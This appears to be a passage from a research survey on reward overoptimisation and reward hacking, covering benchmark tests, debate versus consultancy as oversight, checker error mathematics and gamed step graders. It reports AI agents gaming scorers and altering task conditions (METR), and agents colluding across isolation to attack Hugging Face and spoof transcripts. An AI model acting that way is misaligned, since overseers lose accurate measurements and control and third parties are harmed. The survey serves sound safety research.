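A different kind of test changes a pair of answers in a way that shouldn't affect which one is better, then checks whether the reward model's ranking of them changes. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 such changes to RewardBench. Some were natural, such as paraphrases and typing errors, and others contrived, such as wrapping the text in quotation marks. They tested ten of the highest-ranked reward models, and all lost accuracy, in some cases falling below chance.

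One alteration exposed a flaw in the benchmark's mathematics pairs, where the correct solution always puts the final answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. A policy trained against that model could probably raise its reward by putting its final answers in boxes. Among the seven reward models that output a score directly, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 alterations.

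Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model with a penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. On difficult chat questions, it was about four points less accurate than a normally trained model on the original pairs, but about four points more accurate on altered pairs. A language model judged that the new model led to better outputs than the normally trained one, both under best-of-64 and in a policy fine-tuned on the winning answers, with a win rate of up to 59%. Accuracy on the altered pairs therefore predicted which reward model would lead to better outputs, unlike accuracy on the original pairs.

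This is encouraging, but 64 samples apply only light optimisation pressure, and the researchers did not track how quality changed with more samples. The test can reveal features that a policy might exploit, but not how soon a policy would find them. A reward model could also pass every alteration and still overrate something that none of them changes, such as a confidently stated factual error.

### Checking how the reward scores the policy's own failures

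*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for predicting a particular kind of failure in robots trained with a visual reward model, which uses camera images to score how well the robot has carried out an instruction. In one task, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. After training against a reward model called Robometer, its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but the rate at which it opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged. On a physical robot, training against Robometer increased wrong-drawer failures from 8% to 24% of trials.

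Whether this counts as overoptimisation depends on the true reward. If the true reward counts only successes, the policy is still improving, but if it penalises opening the wrong drawer as much as it rewards opening the right one, training has made the policy slightly worse.

The standard checks did not reveal the problem. In randomly drawn pairs of one success and one failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time, but when the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt, the figure was only 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The overall figure was high because most failures were attempts that made no progress, and Robometer scored these low. Even if every wrong-drawer attempt had outscored every success, the overall figure would still have been about 76%.

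The prediction uses the exponential formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Under light pressure, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average over all outcomes. In Gans's example, the average proxy value is 0.55, so the good answer (0.62) and the hack (0.64) both become more common at the expense of the mediocre answer (0.48). Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so training should increase both successes and wrong-drawer failures, and it did. Stronger pressure favours the outcome with the highest individual scores, and if that outcome is a failure, the success rate eventually falls.

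To apply the check, a developer runs the untrained policy once, labels each attempt by type, scores the attempts and compares the averages. This took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The predictions were right in all nine studies, and the team made seven of them before training. In a task where the robot had to stack a red cube, the team used the check to predict that only one of three cube arrangements was risky. Stacks of the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

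Nine correct predictions out of nine is a good record, but the studies cover only two tasks and nearly all of them use Robometer. The check also requires judgement about which attempts to compare the failures with. For the drawers, Luo and colleagues compared wrong-drawer failures with all attempts. For the cubes, they compared wrong stacks only with correct stacks, because the untrained policy chose a cube by its position, so a wrong stack took the place of a correct one. Comparing wrong stacks with all attempts would probably have raised false alarms. More importantly, somebody has to think of a failure before they can label it, and the check predicts only whether that failure will become more or less frequent, not by how much or at what optimisation pressure the true reward will start to fall.

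Researchers can also use the check to test a repair before training on it. Luo and colleagues changed the reward by moving every object that the instruction did not mention back to its starting position in the simulator, rendering the images again and scoring them with Robometer. In these images, a robot that had opened the wrong drawer seemed to have done nothing, and the average score for such failures dropped from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. The check therefore predicted that training would not increase wrong-drawer failures, and they rose no more than they had with the simulator's own completion signal.

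## Human judgement as the reward signal

Luo's check worked because anyone could see that the robot had opened the wrong drawer. But a person may not notice a failure in a long argument or a complicated program. If people approve of answers because they look right, their approval is itself a proxy, and a policy can raise it by making wrong answers look better.

Experiments with a gold reward model can't show this failure, because they use the gold model's score as the true reward. Even Stiennon's method of asking labellers to compare summaries detects only damage labellers can see. To detect the rest, researchers need tasks whose correct answers they know independently of the judges.

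### More convincing but no more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such tasks. (This is not the Wen whose team compared accuracy with regret.) In the reading task, from the QuALITY dataset, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Several readers with no time limit had determined the correct answers. In the programming task, from the APPS benchmark, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem (34 on average). Both models had about 7 billion parameters.

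The team trained the models with PPO. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions and one fitted to general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming task, they had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model. Judges in a pilot study had mostly used two or three simple tests to check programs, so the team rewarded programs that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests.

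New human judges then assessed outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. On the reading task, 35 people had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. On the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
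|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so we can treat it as constant and work out where the extra approval came from. Approving one more wrong output raises both the approval rate and the judges' error rate, while approving one more correct output raises the approval rate and lowers the error rate. The increase in wrongly approved outputs is therefore half the sum of the changes in the two rates. For programming, this is about 14.3 points, which is the entire rise in approval. For reading with the task-specific reward model, wrongly approved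 answers rose by 10.8 points and rightly approved ones fell by 4.8, leaving the judges wrong more than half the time.

The team also trained models with correctness itself as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled judges far less often, so the misleading answers were probably caused by flaws in the other rewards, not by PPO. In the reading task, the models trained on flawed rewards invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting themselves. In the programming task, they wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the judges' own tests. One program passed every test its judge wrote, but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and its error was easier to find.

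The time limit probably matters a lot. Three minutes isn't enough for most people to read 5,000 tokens, so the judges had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Wen and colleagues also measured only the start and end of training, so their results don't show how much optimisation it takes before approval and correctness diverge. They do show that a developer can't always detect overoptimisation by asking new judges, because they may make the same mistakes as the people who supplied the training data.

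### One adviser or two

A developer can change what the judge sees instead of replacing the judge. In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with *consultancy*, where a single system argues for one answer.

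The experiments used science-fiction stories from QuALITY, which the debaters and consultants could read but the judges could not. In debate, two copies of a model each defended one of two answers for three rounds. In each round, both copies wrote their arguments at the same time, after seeing the earlier rounds. In consultancy, one model defended an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked questions. Transcripts in both settings were limited to 900 words, and software marked which quotations came from the story. Consultancy resembles ordinary RLHF in that the judge hears only from the system being judged.

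The researchers used best-of-n sampling to make the models more persuasive. A model wrote n candidate arguments, and a second model, which had not seen the story, selected the one most likely to persuade the judge. With n = 16, this selection amounts to about 1.8 nats per argument by the usual formula, or 5.5 nats over three rounds. They measured persuasiveness by how often the judge sided with a model, a measure that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. The judge's approval was therefore the proxy, and the judge's accuracy showed whether it still tracked the truth.

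With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive and fell as consultants became more persuasive. With best-of-16, the judge was right 76% of the time in debate and 54% in consultancy, compared with 48% when it saw only the question and the two answers. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their skill. Consultants improved most at defending wrong answers.

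This study compares how well two oversight methods, consultancy and debate, withstand optimisation. The researchers varied the optimisation pressure while keeping the task, models and selection method the same. More pressure made the judge's verdict less accurate under consultancy and more accurate under debate, at least over the range tested.

Human judges were right 88% of the time in debate, 78% in consultancy and 60% without any help. In debate and consultancy, they saw only arguments chosen by best-of-16, so the human results cover just one level of optimisation for each. The evidence that accuracy in the two settings moves in opposite directions as optimisation increases comes entirely from AI judges.

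The trend in consultancy may also owe something to a gullible judge. Because half the assigned answers are wrong, accuracy is

accuracy = ½ + ½ × (approval of right answers − approval of wrong answers)

A consultant that always convinces the judge therefore brings accuracy down to 50%. Debate doesn't have this effect, because one side wins only when the other loses, so the average win rate stays at one half even if both sides improve. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, Julian Michael points out that the AI judge accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. At that rate, the judge's accuracy could not have exceeded 60%.

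In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael and two colleagues repeated the comparison with a judge trained to give well-calibrated probabilities and debaters trained by a variant of DPO. Debate was the only method in which judge accuracy rose significantly with the model's skill. The favourable trend for debate therefore held with a better judge and trained debaters, though the experiment still used QuALITY stories that the judge could see only through quotations.

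Assigning the answers probably also makes the consultancy results worse than those of ordinary training would be. A policy in training can choose its answer, and if correct answers are easier to defend, training would favour them.

### Whether the judge can follow the exposure

The main reason to expect debate to withstand optimisation is that the opponent is rewarded for exposing a lie. If both sides become more capable, the liar gets better at hiding the flaw, but the opponent gets better at finding it. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a 2026 forum post, summarises a second, theoretical argument. A single adviser can prove an answer to a judge with limited time only if the answer has a proof short enough to check, which covers the class of problems called NP. With two perfect debaters and enough turns, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that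 most computer scientists believe is much larger. The debaters narrow their disagreement until it concerns a claim small enough for the judge to check.

The proof assumes that the judge can check that last claim reliably and that the honest debater can find the flaw, but either assumption may fail. A dishonest debater might make an argument so long and intricate that finding its flaw takes far more computation than constructing it did. Researchers call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. Even if the honest debater finds the flaw, the judge may not recognise it.

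Khan's experiment made judging easier by verifying the debaters' quotations from the story. When debaters could not quote the story, AI judges were less accurate, because the debater with the wrong answer could invent events that supported it. Many real questions have no text that software can check quotations against.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how far rhetoric alone can shift a human judge. They generated debates about detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for example by adding jargon, padding or fallacies. Each of 369 participants judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). They kept only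 rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so typical jargon or padding may have a smaller effect. They also rewrote only one side at a time. If training taught both debaters the same tricks, the effects might partly cancel, but the verdicts could still become noisier.

Debate helped human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The judges chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy instead of debate, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). However, the debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so a drift towards guessing could account for about half of its gain. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved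 from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. The study did not vary how persuasive the debaters were.

Human judges may now face much more persuasive systems than those in the 2024 experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, found that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The paper did not study reward signals or whether the persuasion led people towards the truth, so it indicates only how much pressure a judge could be under. Its explanation for the advantage is that the AI systems supplied more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI restricted to human speed and message length. Limits on length may therefore be important whenever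 people judge AI arguments.

### Training against a weaker judge

Reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than people can supply, so researchers who study debate as a training signal usually replace the human judge with a language model weaker than the debaters. Most of them measure the accuracy of the answers the policy learns to give, rather than the judge's accuracy.

Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, approximated training by best-of-n. Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed solutions, and a smaller open model judged them. On coding problems, selecting up to the best of 20 solutions by the judge's score raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Best-of-20 is only about 2 nats of optimisation, far less than the reward models in Gao's experiments withstood, although the team had picked problems that Sonnet solved less than 60% of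 the time. When the judge also saw a critique of each solution, selection raised accuracy instead. Selecting the critiques for persuasiveness as well made no significant difference, so an ordinary critic was apparently enough at this level of optimisation. With only 28 questions across three kinds of task, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on competition mathematics to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a frozen judge, the smaller Flash Lite. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge's approval was the reward. In debate, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was one minus the reward for the solution.

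Under the baseline, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained text made to look like a comment from the judge or the critic. Under debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the known correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline's peak and that result. The stability is more useful than the two extra points, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

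Some of that stability may come from weaker optimisation pressure. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Kenton and colleagues plot accuracy against training steps, so the curves don't show how far each policy had moved from its starting point.

Debate also worked only with a word limit on critiques. Without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably teach the players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. However, a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

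*Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, a 2026 post by Wells and colleagues, describes a critic that learned to exploit its judge. The critic condemned every solution in harsh language, and the judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, increasingly rejected correct ones. Yet the solver's accuracy kept rising and ended above that of a policy trained without a critic. Reinforcement learning responds to differences in reward, so a judge that rejects nearly everything can still provide a useful training signal if it rejects correct solutions even slightly less often than wrong ones. Judge accuracy, the measure in Khan's study, can therefore fall while the policy improves. Each method was trained only once, and the team put more effort into the debate prompts than into the baseline's.

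Other results suggest that debate protects a judge from optimisation pressure but gives it little new information. In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a weak classifier judged a picture from four of its 36 squares, chosen by agents that could see the whole picture. The experimenters varied the pressure by having the agents choose squares in ways that ranged from picking at random to picking the best possible set. With a frozen judge, answers in consultancy became less accurate as the pressure rose, on all six versions of the image data, while answers in debate stayed about as accurate. But even at its best, debate barely beat consultancy with randomly chosen squares. When the experimenters trained the judge on the evidence each method produced, debate had no clear advantage over consultancy.

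*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that, without any training of the debaters, a critic helped the judge only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. In the comments on a forum post about the work, *When does debate help a weak judge*, the team agreed that its version of debate was not adversarial, so this condition may not apply in the same form to critics trained to win.

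## Automatic graders for mathematics, code and agents

Competition mathematics problems have known answers, so Kenton's team could see accuracy fall while the judge's approval rose. Researchers can similarly run a program on tests they didn't use for training or selection. In both fields they can measure much of the true reward directly, without a gold reward model, but not all of it. A correct final answer can follow from invalid reasoning, and a program can pass every test and still be unreadable or insecure.

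The proxies in these fields are automatic graders. Some are neural networks: an *answer grader* (or outcome reward model) reads a whole solution and estimates whether it is right, while a *step grader* (or process reward model) scores each step. Developers can also use an ordinary program, such as a test suite for code or a proof checker for formal mathematics. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a step grader only predicts whether a step is right, so a policy can game it as it can an answer grader.

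A grading program applies fixed rules, which may leave something out. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives the example of a task to return the positive numbers in a list. One model's solution wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the tests contained only whole numbers. A proof checker doesn't make this kind of mistake, since any proof it accepts is valid. Wang and colleagues describe a different gap: any grader that checks only the final answer gives the same reward to a careful derivation and a lucky guess with invented reasoning, so training doesn't favour the derivation.

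### Early results with mathematics problems

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, found a turning point for an answer grader. They collected 8,500 school mathematics problems and fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to write solutions. For each training problem they sampled 100 solutions, marked each by its final answer, and trained a second model to predict the mark. At test time they used this grader for best-of-n.

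When a 6-billion-parameter grader chose among 100 candidate solutions from a model of the same size, the results were slightly better than those of a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to write solutions without a grader. Accuracy rose up to 400 candidates, or about 5 nats by the usual formula, and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a wider search eventually finds wrong solutions that the grader rates highly. A large solution-writing model with a small grader did much better than the reverse, and they suspect that the grader often relied on fairly coarse cues.

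Their remedy was to let the highest-ranked solutions vote on the final answer. This worked best with the top three to five of 100 candidates voting, and with about the top 30 of 3,200. Voting probably helps because one overrated solution can no longer decide the outcome, but it would not help if many overrated solutions shared the same wrong answer.

In 2023 Hunter Lightman, Cobbe and others at OpenAI compared answer graders with step graders on MATH, a harder set of problems. They published a dataset of 800,000 human labels for individual steps. The step grader stayed ahead of the answer grader as the number of candidates grew, and the solutions it selected were correct on 78% of a representative sample of test problems. This is probably partly because step labels are better training data. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that marking by final answer counts a flawed solution as good if it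 happens to reach the right number. The experiment tested only best-of-n, not training a policy against the grader.

### A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers

A test suite usually gives a verdict of pass or fail instead of a score. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, independently of its other attempts. A checker accepts every correct answer, but also accepts a share f of the wrong ones. The model keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer, then submits it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this answer is correct is

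P(correct | accepted) = p / (p + (1 − p) f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. Rejected answers are thrown away, so an answer accepted on the thousandth attempt is as likely to be correct as one accepted on the first. If p is 0.2 and f is 0.1, the probability that an accepted answer is correct is 0.2/0.28, or about 71%, however many answers are sampled.

If the model may make only N attempts, it sometimes has nothing to submit. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this case. Writing s for the chance that the checker accepts any one attempt, which is p + (1 − p) f, the formula is

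P(correct answer submitted) = (p / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

| Attempts allowed | At least one attempt correct | Correct answer submitted | Wrong answer submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| 2 | 36% | 34% | 14% |
| 5 | 67% | 58% | 23% |
| 10 | 89% | 69% | 28% |
| 20 | 99% | 71% | 29% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 71% | 29% |

The second column shows what a perfect checker would achieve. The imperfect checker does nearly as well for the first two attempts. Iyengar proves that its shortfall is at most N times f, so with a false acceptance rate of one in a thousand, ten attempts lose at most one percentage point.

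Stroebl and colleagues consider wrongly rejected answers a smaller problem than wrongly accepted ones, because the model can try again. That is true for a proof checker, but if f is above zero, every extra attempt also gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. In the example, a checker that rejected a fifth of correct answers would lower the ceiling from 71% to 67%.

The plateau also makes sense in terms of KL. Allowing unlimited attempts is equivalent to OpenAI's example of drawing until an output lands in a favoured set. If the checker always gives the same verdict on the same answer, the KL is log(1/s), which is 1.27 nats here, and further attempts add no optimisation pressure.

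When a grader gives scores, choosing from more candidates increasingly selects the highest-scoring answers. Iyengar shows that accuracy then approaches the share of those answers that are correct. If most of them are wrong, accuracy can rise at first and then fall, which would explain the decline that Cobbe's team saw beyond 400 candidates.

### When more attempts do harm

In the table above, the numbers of correct and wrong submissions grow in a fixed ratio, so the model should either keep trying or not try at all. Trying is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 2.5 times the reward for a correct one. When problems differ in difficulty, there is a point beyond which more attempts stop being worthwhile.

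Suppose the model solves half of all problems with probability 0.5 and the other half with probability 0.01, while f stays at 0.1. A wrong submission loses as many points as a correct one gains, and submitting nothing scores zero.

| Attempts allowed | Correct | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 7.5% | 18.1 points |
| 2 | 37.2% | 13.0% | 24.2 points |
| 3 | 42.7% | 17.4% | 25.2 points |
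| 5 | 46.6% | 24.4% | 22.3 points |
| 10 | 48.6% | 35.6% | 12.9 points |
| 50 | 50.0% | 49.8% | 0.2 points |

The first few attempts settle most of the easy problems. Later attempts go mainly to the hard ones, where about nine in ten accepted answers are wrong. The net benefit therefore peaks at three attempts, even though the checker's error rate never changes.

Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They used its original tests as the checker and a much larger set of hidden tests to decide which programs were correct. The share of wrong programs among the submissions rose with the number of attempts, steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and gradually for the Code Llama models. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models they plotted. With larger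 penalties, it could be zero. These figures ignore the cost of computation, which would lower them further.

They also found that programs that passed the original tests were less likely to be correct when they came from a weaker model. Some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. This is compatible with Iyengar's finding that tests accept a larger share of a stronger model's wrong programs, because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs. Suppose a weak model is right 20% of the time and 10% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 80% of the time and 20% of its wrong programs pass. An accepted program is then correct 71% of the time for the weak model and 95% of the time for the strong one.

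In practice, problems differ greatly in difficulty. On a sample of 128 MATH problems, Llama 3 8B's attempts are correct 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer 96% of the time. Iyengar calculates only 61% from the measured solve rates, because the model almost never solves 44 of them. With many more attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer reaches 98%, but the accuracy of choosing the most common answer levels off near 43%. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which released these samples, shows that this is because the model finds the correct answer to many problems too rarely for it to win a vote.

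Adding more AI judges to reduce false acceptances can increase them instead if the judges share mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems passed at least six of eight judges. Suppose that a third of wrong answers each have a 0.75 probability of passing any given judge, the other wrong answers 0.05, and correct answers 0.9. One judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 28% of wrong ones. A majority vote of very many judges accepts all the correct answers and 33% of the wrong ones. False acceptances have grown by a larger factor than true ones, so the ceiling on accuracy falls slightly. Iyengar proves that extra verdicts do harm exactly when false acceptances grow by the larger factor. Real judges met this condition on the mathematics problems, but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

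### Step graders under three levels of pressure

All these calculations keep f fixed, which is reasonable when a model only samples answers and a checker only selects among them, but training changes the answers the model produces. A policy that produced only wrong answers that the checker accepts would earn the same perfect reward as one that was always right, so the reward does not prevent f from rising towards one during training. Stroebl's plateau is therefore optimistic when applied to reinforcement learning.

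*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested three step graders under three levels of pressure: two Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and a Qwen model with 7 billion. Skywork estimates the chance of eventual success after each step, so the researchers used its last score. Qwen is designed to find the first wrong step, so they used its lowest score.

At the lowest level, the researchers edited existing solutions without any optimisation and measured how much the scores changed on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewording a solution or changing its length moved the scores by at most 0.04 on average. Edits that broke the logic had less consistent effects. Inserting an invented assumption lowered Qwen's score by 0.78 on average, but the larger Skywork model's by only 0.15. Removing the question lowered their scores by only 0.07 and 0.20 respectively. The paper is inconsistent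 about a third edit, which paired a solution with the wrong question. Its text describes Skywork as much better at detecting the mismatch, but its summary statistics give Qwen the larger average drop.

At the next level, the researchers used the grader's own gradients to search for short strings that raised the scores of flawed solutions. A 100-token string raised the small Skywork grader's average score from 0.24 to 0.95. The same string raised the average for solutions to new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. It had little effect on the larger Skywork model, whose average on the new problems rose from 0.32 to 0.38, and Qwen's average fell. The search used only eight solutions, and the test used another eight.

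At the highest level, reinforcement learning, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, with the grader's score as the only reward. Under the small Skywork grader, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. Under Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. This answer received a perfect score because the reward was the lowest score given to any step, and an answer without mathematics has no wrong steps.

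Qwen resisted the gradient search better than either Skywork model, but it failed completely when a policy was trained against it. The search could only add text to a flawed solution, while the policy could leave the solution out. A developer who ranked the graders by their resistance to adversarial strings would have picked Qwen.

To find out what the policy had learned from Skywork, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. They conclude that 43% of the gain came from style. The other 57% isn't evidence of better reasoning, because accuracy had hardly changed. The result also suggests that wording can affect a grader's scores for optimised solutions even when it doesn't affect them for ordinary ones. The comparison is inexact because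 the editing tests used the larger Skywork model and the training used the smaller one.

The experiment shows a very large gap between proxy and true reward, but gives little evidence about turning points. Such a small policy could solve almost none of these problems to begin with, so its accuracy had little room to fall. A policy that started at 40% accuracy would have been more informative. The curves also measure optimisation in training steps instead of KL.

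### Current agents and their scorers

*Agents* are language models that use tools to work through a task, for instance by writing and running code. Their graders are often programs that run in the same environment, so an agent may be able to raise its score by interfering with the grader. Wang and colleagues place this at the top of a four-level scale of reward hacking. At the lower levels, a policy exaggerates surface features such as length, finds shortcuts that look like real solutions, or exploits a judge's biases. At the top level, it alters the tests, tools or records through which people see the result. In the earlier formula, this drives f towards one without changing the agent's ability to solve the task. If the agent does this knowingly, it is a case of adversarial Goodhart.

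METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports such behaviour in models from several developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave the models software and AI research tasks. It had tested these tasks on people and earlier agents to make the tasks robust to cheating. The models still exploited errors in the scoring code or changed the conditions of the task, often successfully. When asked, they gave answers that disavowed cheating and showed awareness that users would not want it, so they didn't seem to have misunderstood the request. A reward model designed only to handle unclear instructions would not fix this.

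Reinforcement learning for reasoning appears to make models much more likely to exploit flaws in a task's specification, and a larger reasoning budget seems to raise the rate slightly. This is some evidence that more optimisation leads to more hacking, but nobody has published a turning point for a current frontier agent. To measure one, a laboratory would have to save many versions of a model from a single training run and count the tasks each version really solved, using a check the agent could not influence. Outside evaluators usually see only the finished model and don't know how hard the developer optimised it or against what, so they can't tell whether a difference between two models' hacking rates comes from more training, different tasks or a better grader.

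Reward hacking can make even a finished model's true success rate hard to establish. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's usual measure is the *50% time horizon*, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software. Counting the cheating attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which the tests are reliable. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

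Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks and solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the evaluator drops those attempts. The horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so these tasks are longer than the model's horizon under the first rule and shorter under the other two. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly without the shortcut. Counting it as success measures something closer to the proxy. Dropping the attempts can also bias the result, since a model may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that dropping Sol's cheating attempts also removed data from some of the most informative tasks.

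Neither 11.3 nor 270 hours is the true reward, and both figures depend on how well METR detects cheating, so the difference between them only resembles a proxy-gold gap. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, which raises a question about its independence, but they probably had little influence on an account this unfavourable to the measurement.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents developed a general way of cheating on the evaluation within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept it. About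 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. According to METR's reconstruction, summarised in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the main motive was to understand how the scorer worked.

These agents investigated the scorer themselves, within a single evaluation, whereas in Gao's reward-model experiments an algorithm with no information about the reward model's flaws gradually moved the policy towards them. KL from a base policy would be a poor measure of the optimisation pressure from such an investigation, since a model can investigate at length without any change to its weights. The time, computation and communication available to the agents might be better measures, but the incident provides no controlled comparison for any of them.

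The missing measurement could also be hard to make. An evaluator who distrusts the scorer would normally read the transcripts to see which tasks an agent really solved, but noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

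## Small environments where the true reward is known

In a small simulated world, the experimenter writes the true reward and can calculate how much of it any policy earns, unlike in tests of frontier agents. Such worlds are also simple enough for researchers to prove theorems about every possible proxy.

The standard model is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of states, actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Each action earns a reward that depends on the state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies that reward once for each step of delay. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

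Suppose a garden robot makes half its visits to a lawn and half to a hedge, whatever it does. It can mow or wait at the lawn, and trim or wait at the hedge. Two numbers describe any policy: x, the share of lawn visits on which it mows, and y, the share of hedge visits on which it trims. Every policy is a point in a square, and the corners are the four policies that never randomise. If the reward is 4 for mowing, 3 for trimming and 0 for waiting, the expected reward is proportional to 4x + 3y.

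The general version of these coordinates is the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy takes each action a in each state s, with later steps counting for less:

η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ × P(state s and action a at step t)

The expected reward is the sum of η(s, a) × R(s, a) over all states and actions. The possible occupancy measures η form a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners correspond to policies that never randomise. With S states and A actions, the polytope has S(A − 1) dimensions, which is two for the garden robot. Expected reward is linear over this shape, so it rises steadily in one direction and is highest at a corner.

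### Proxies that can never mislead

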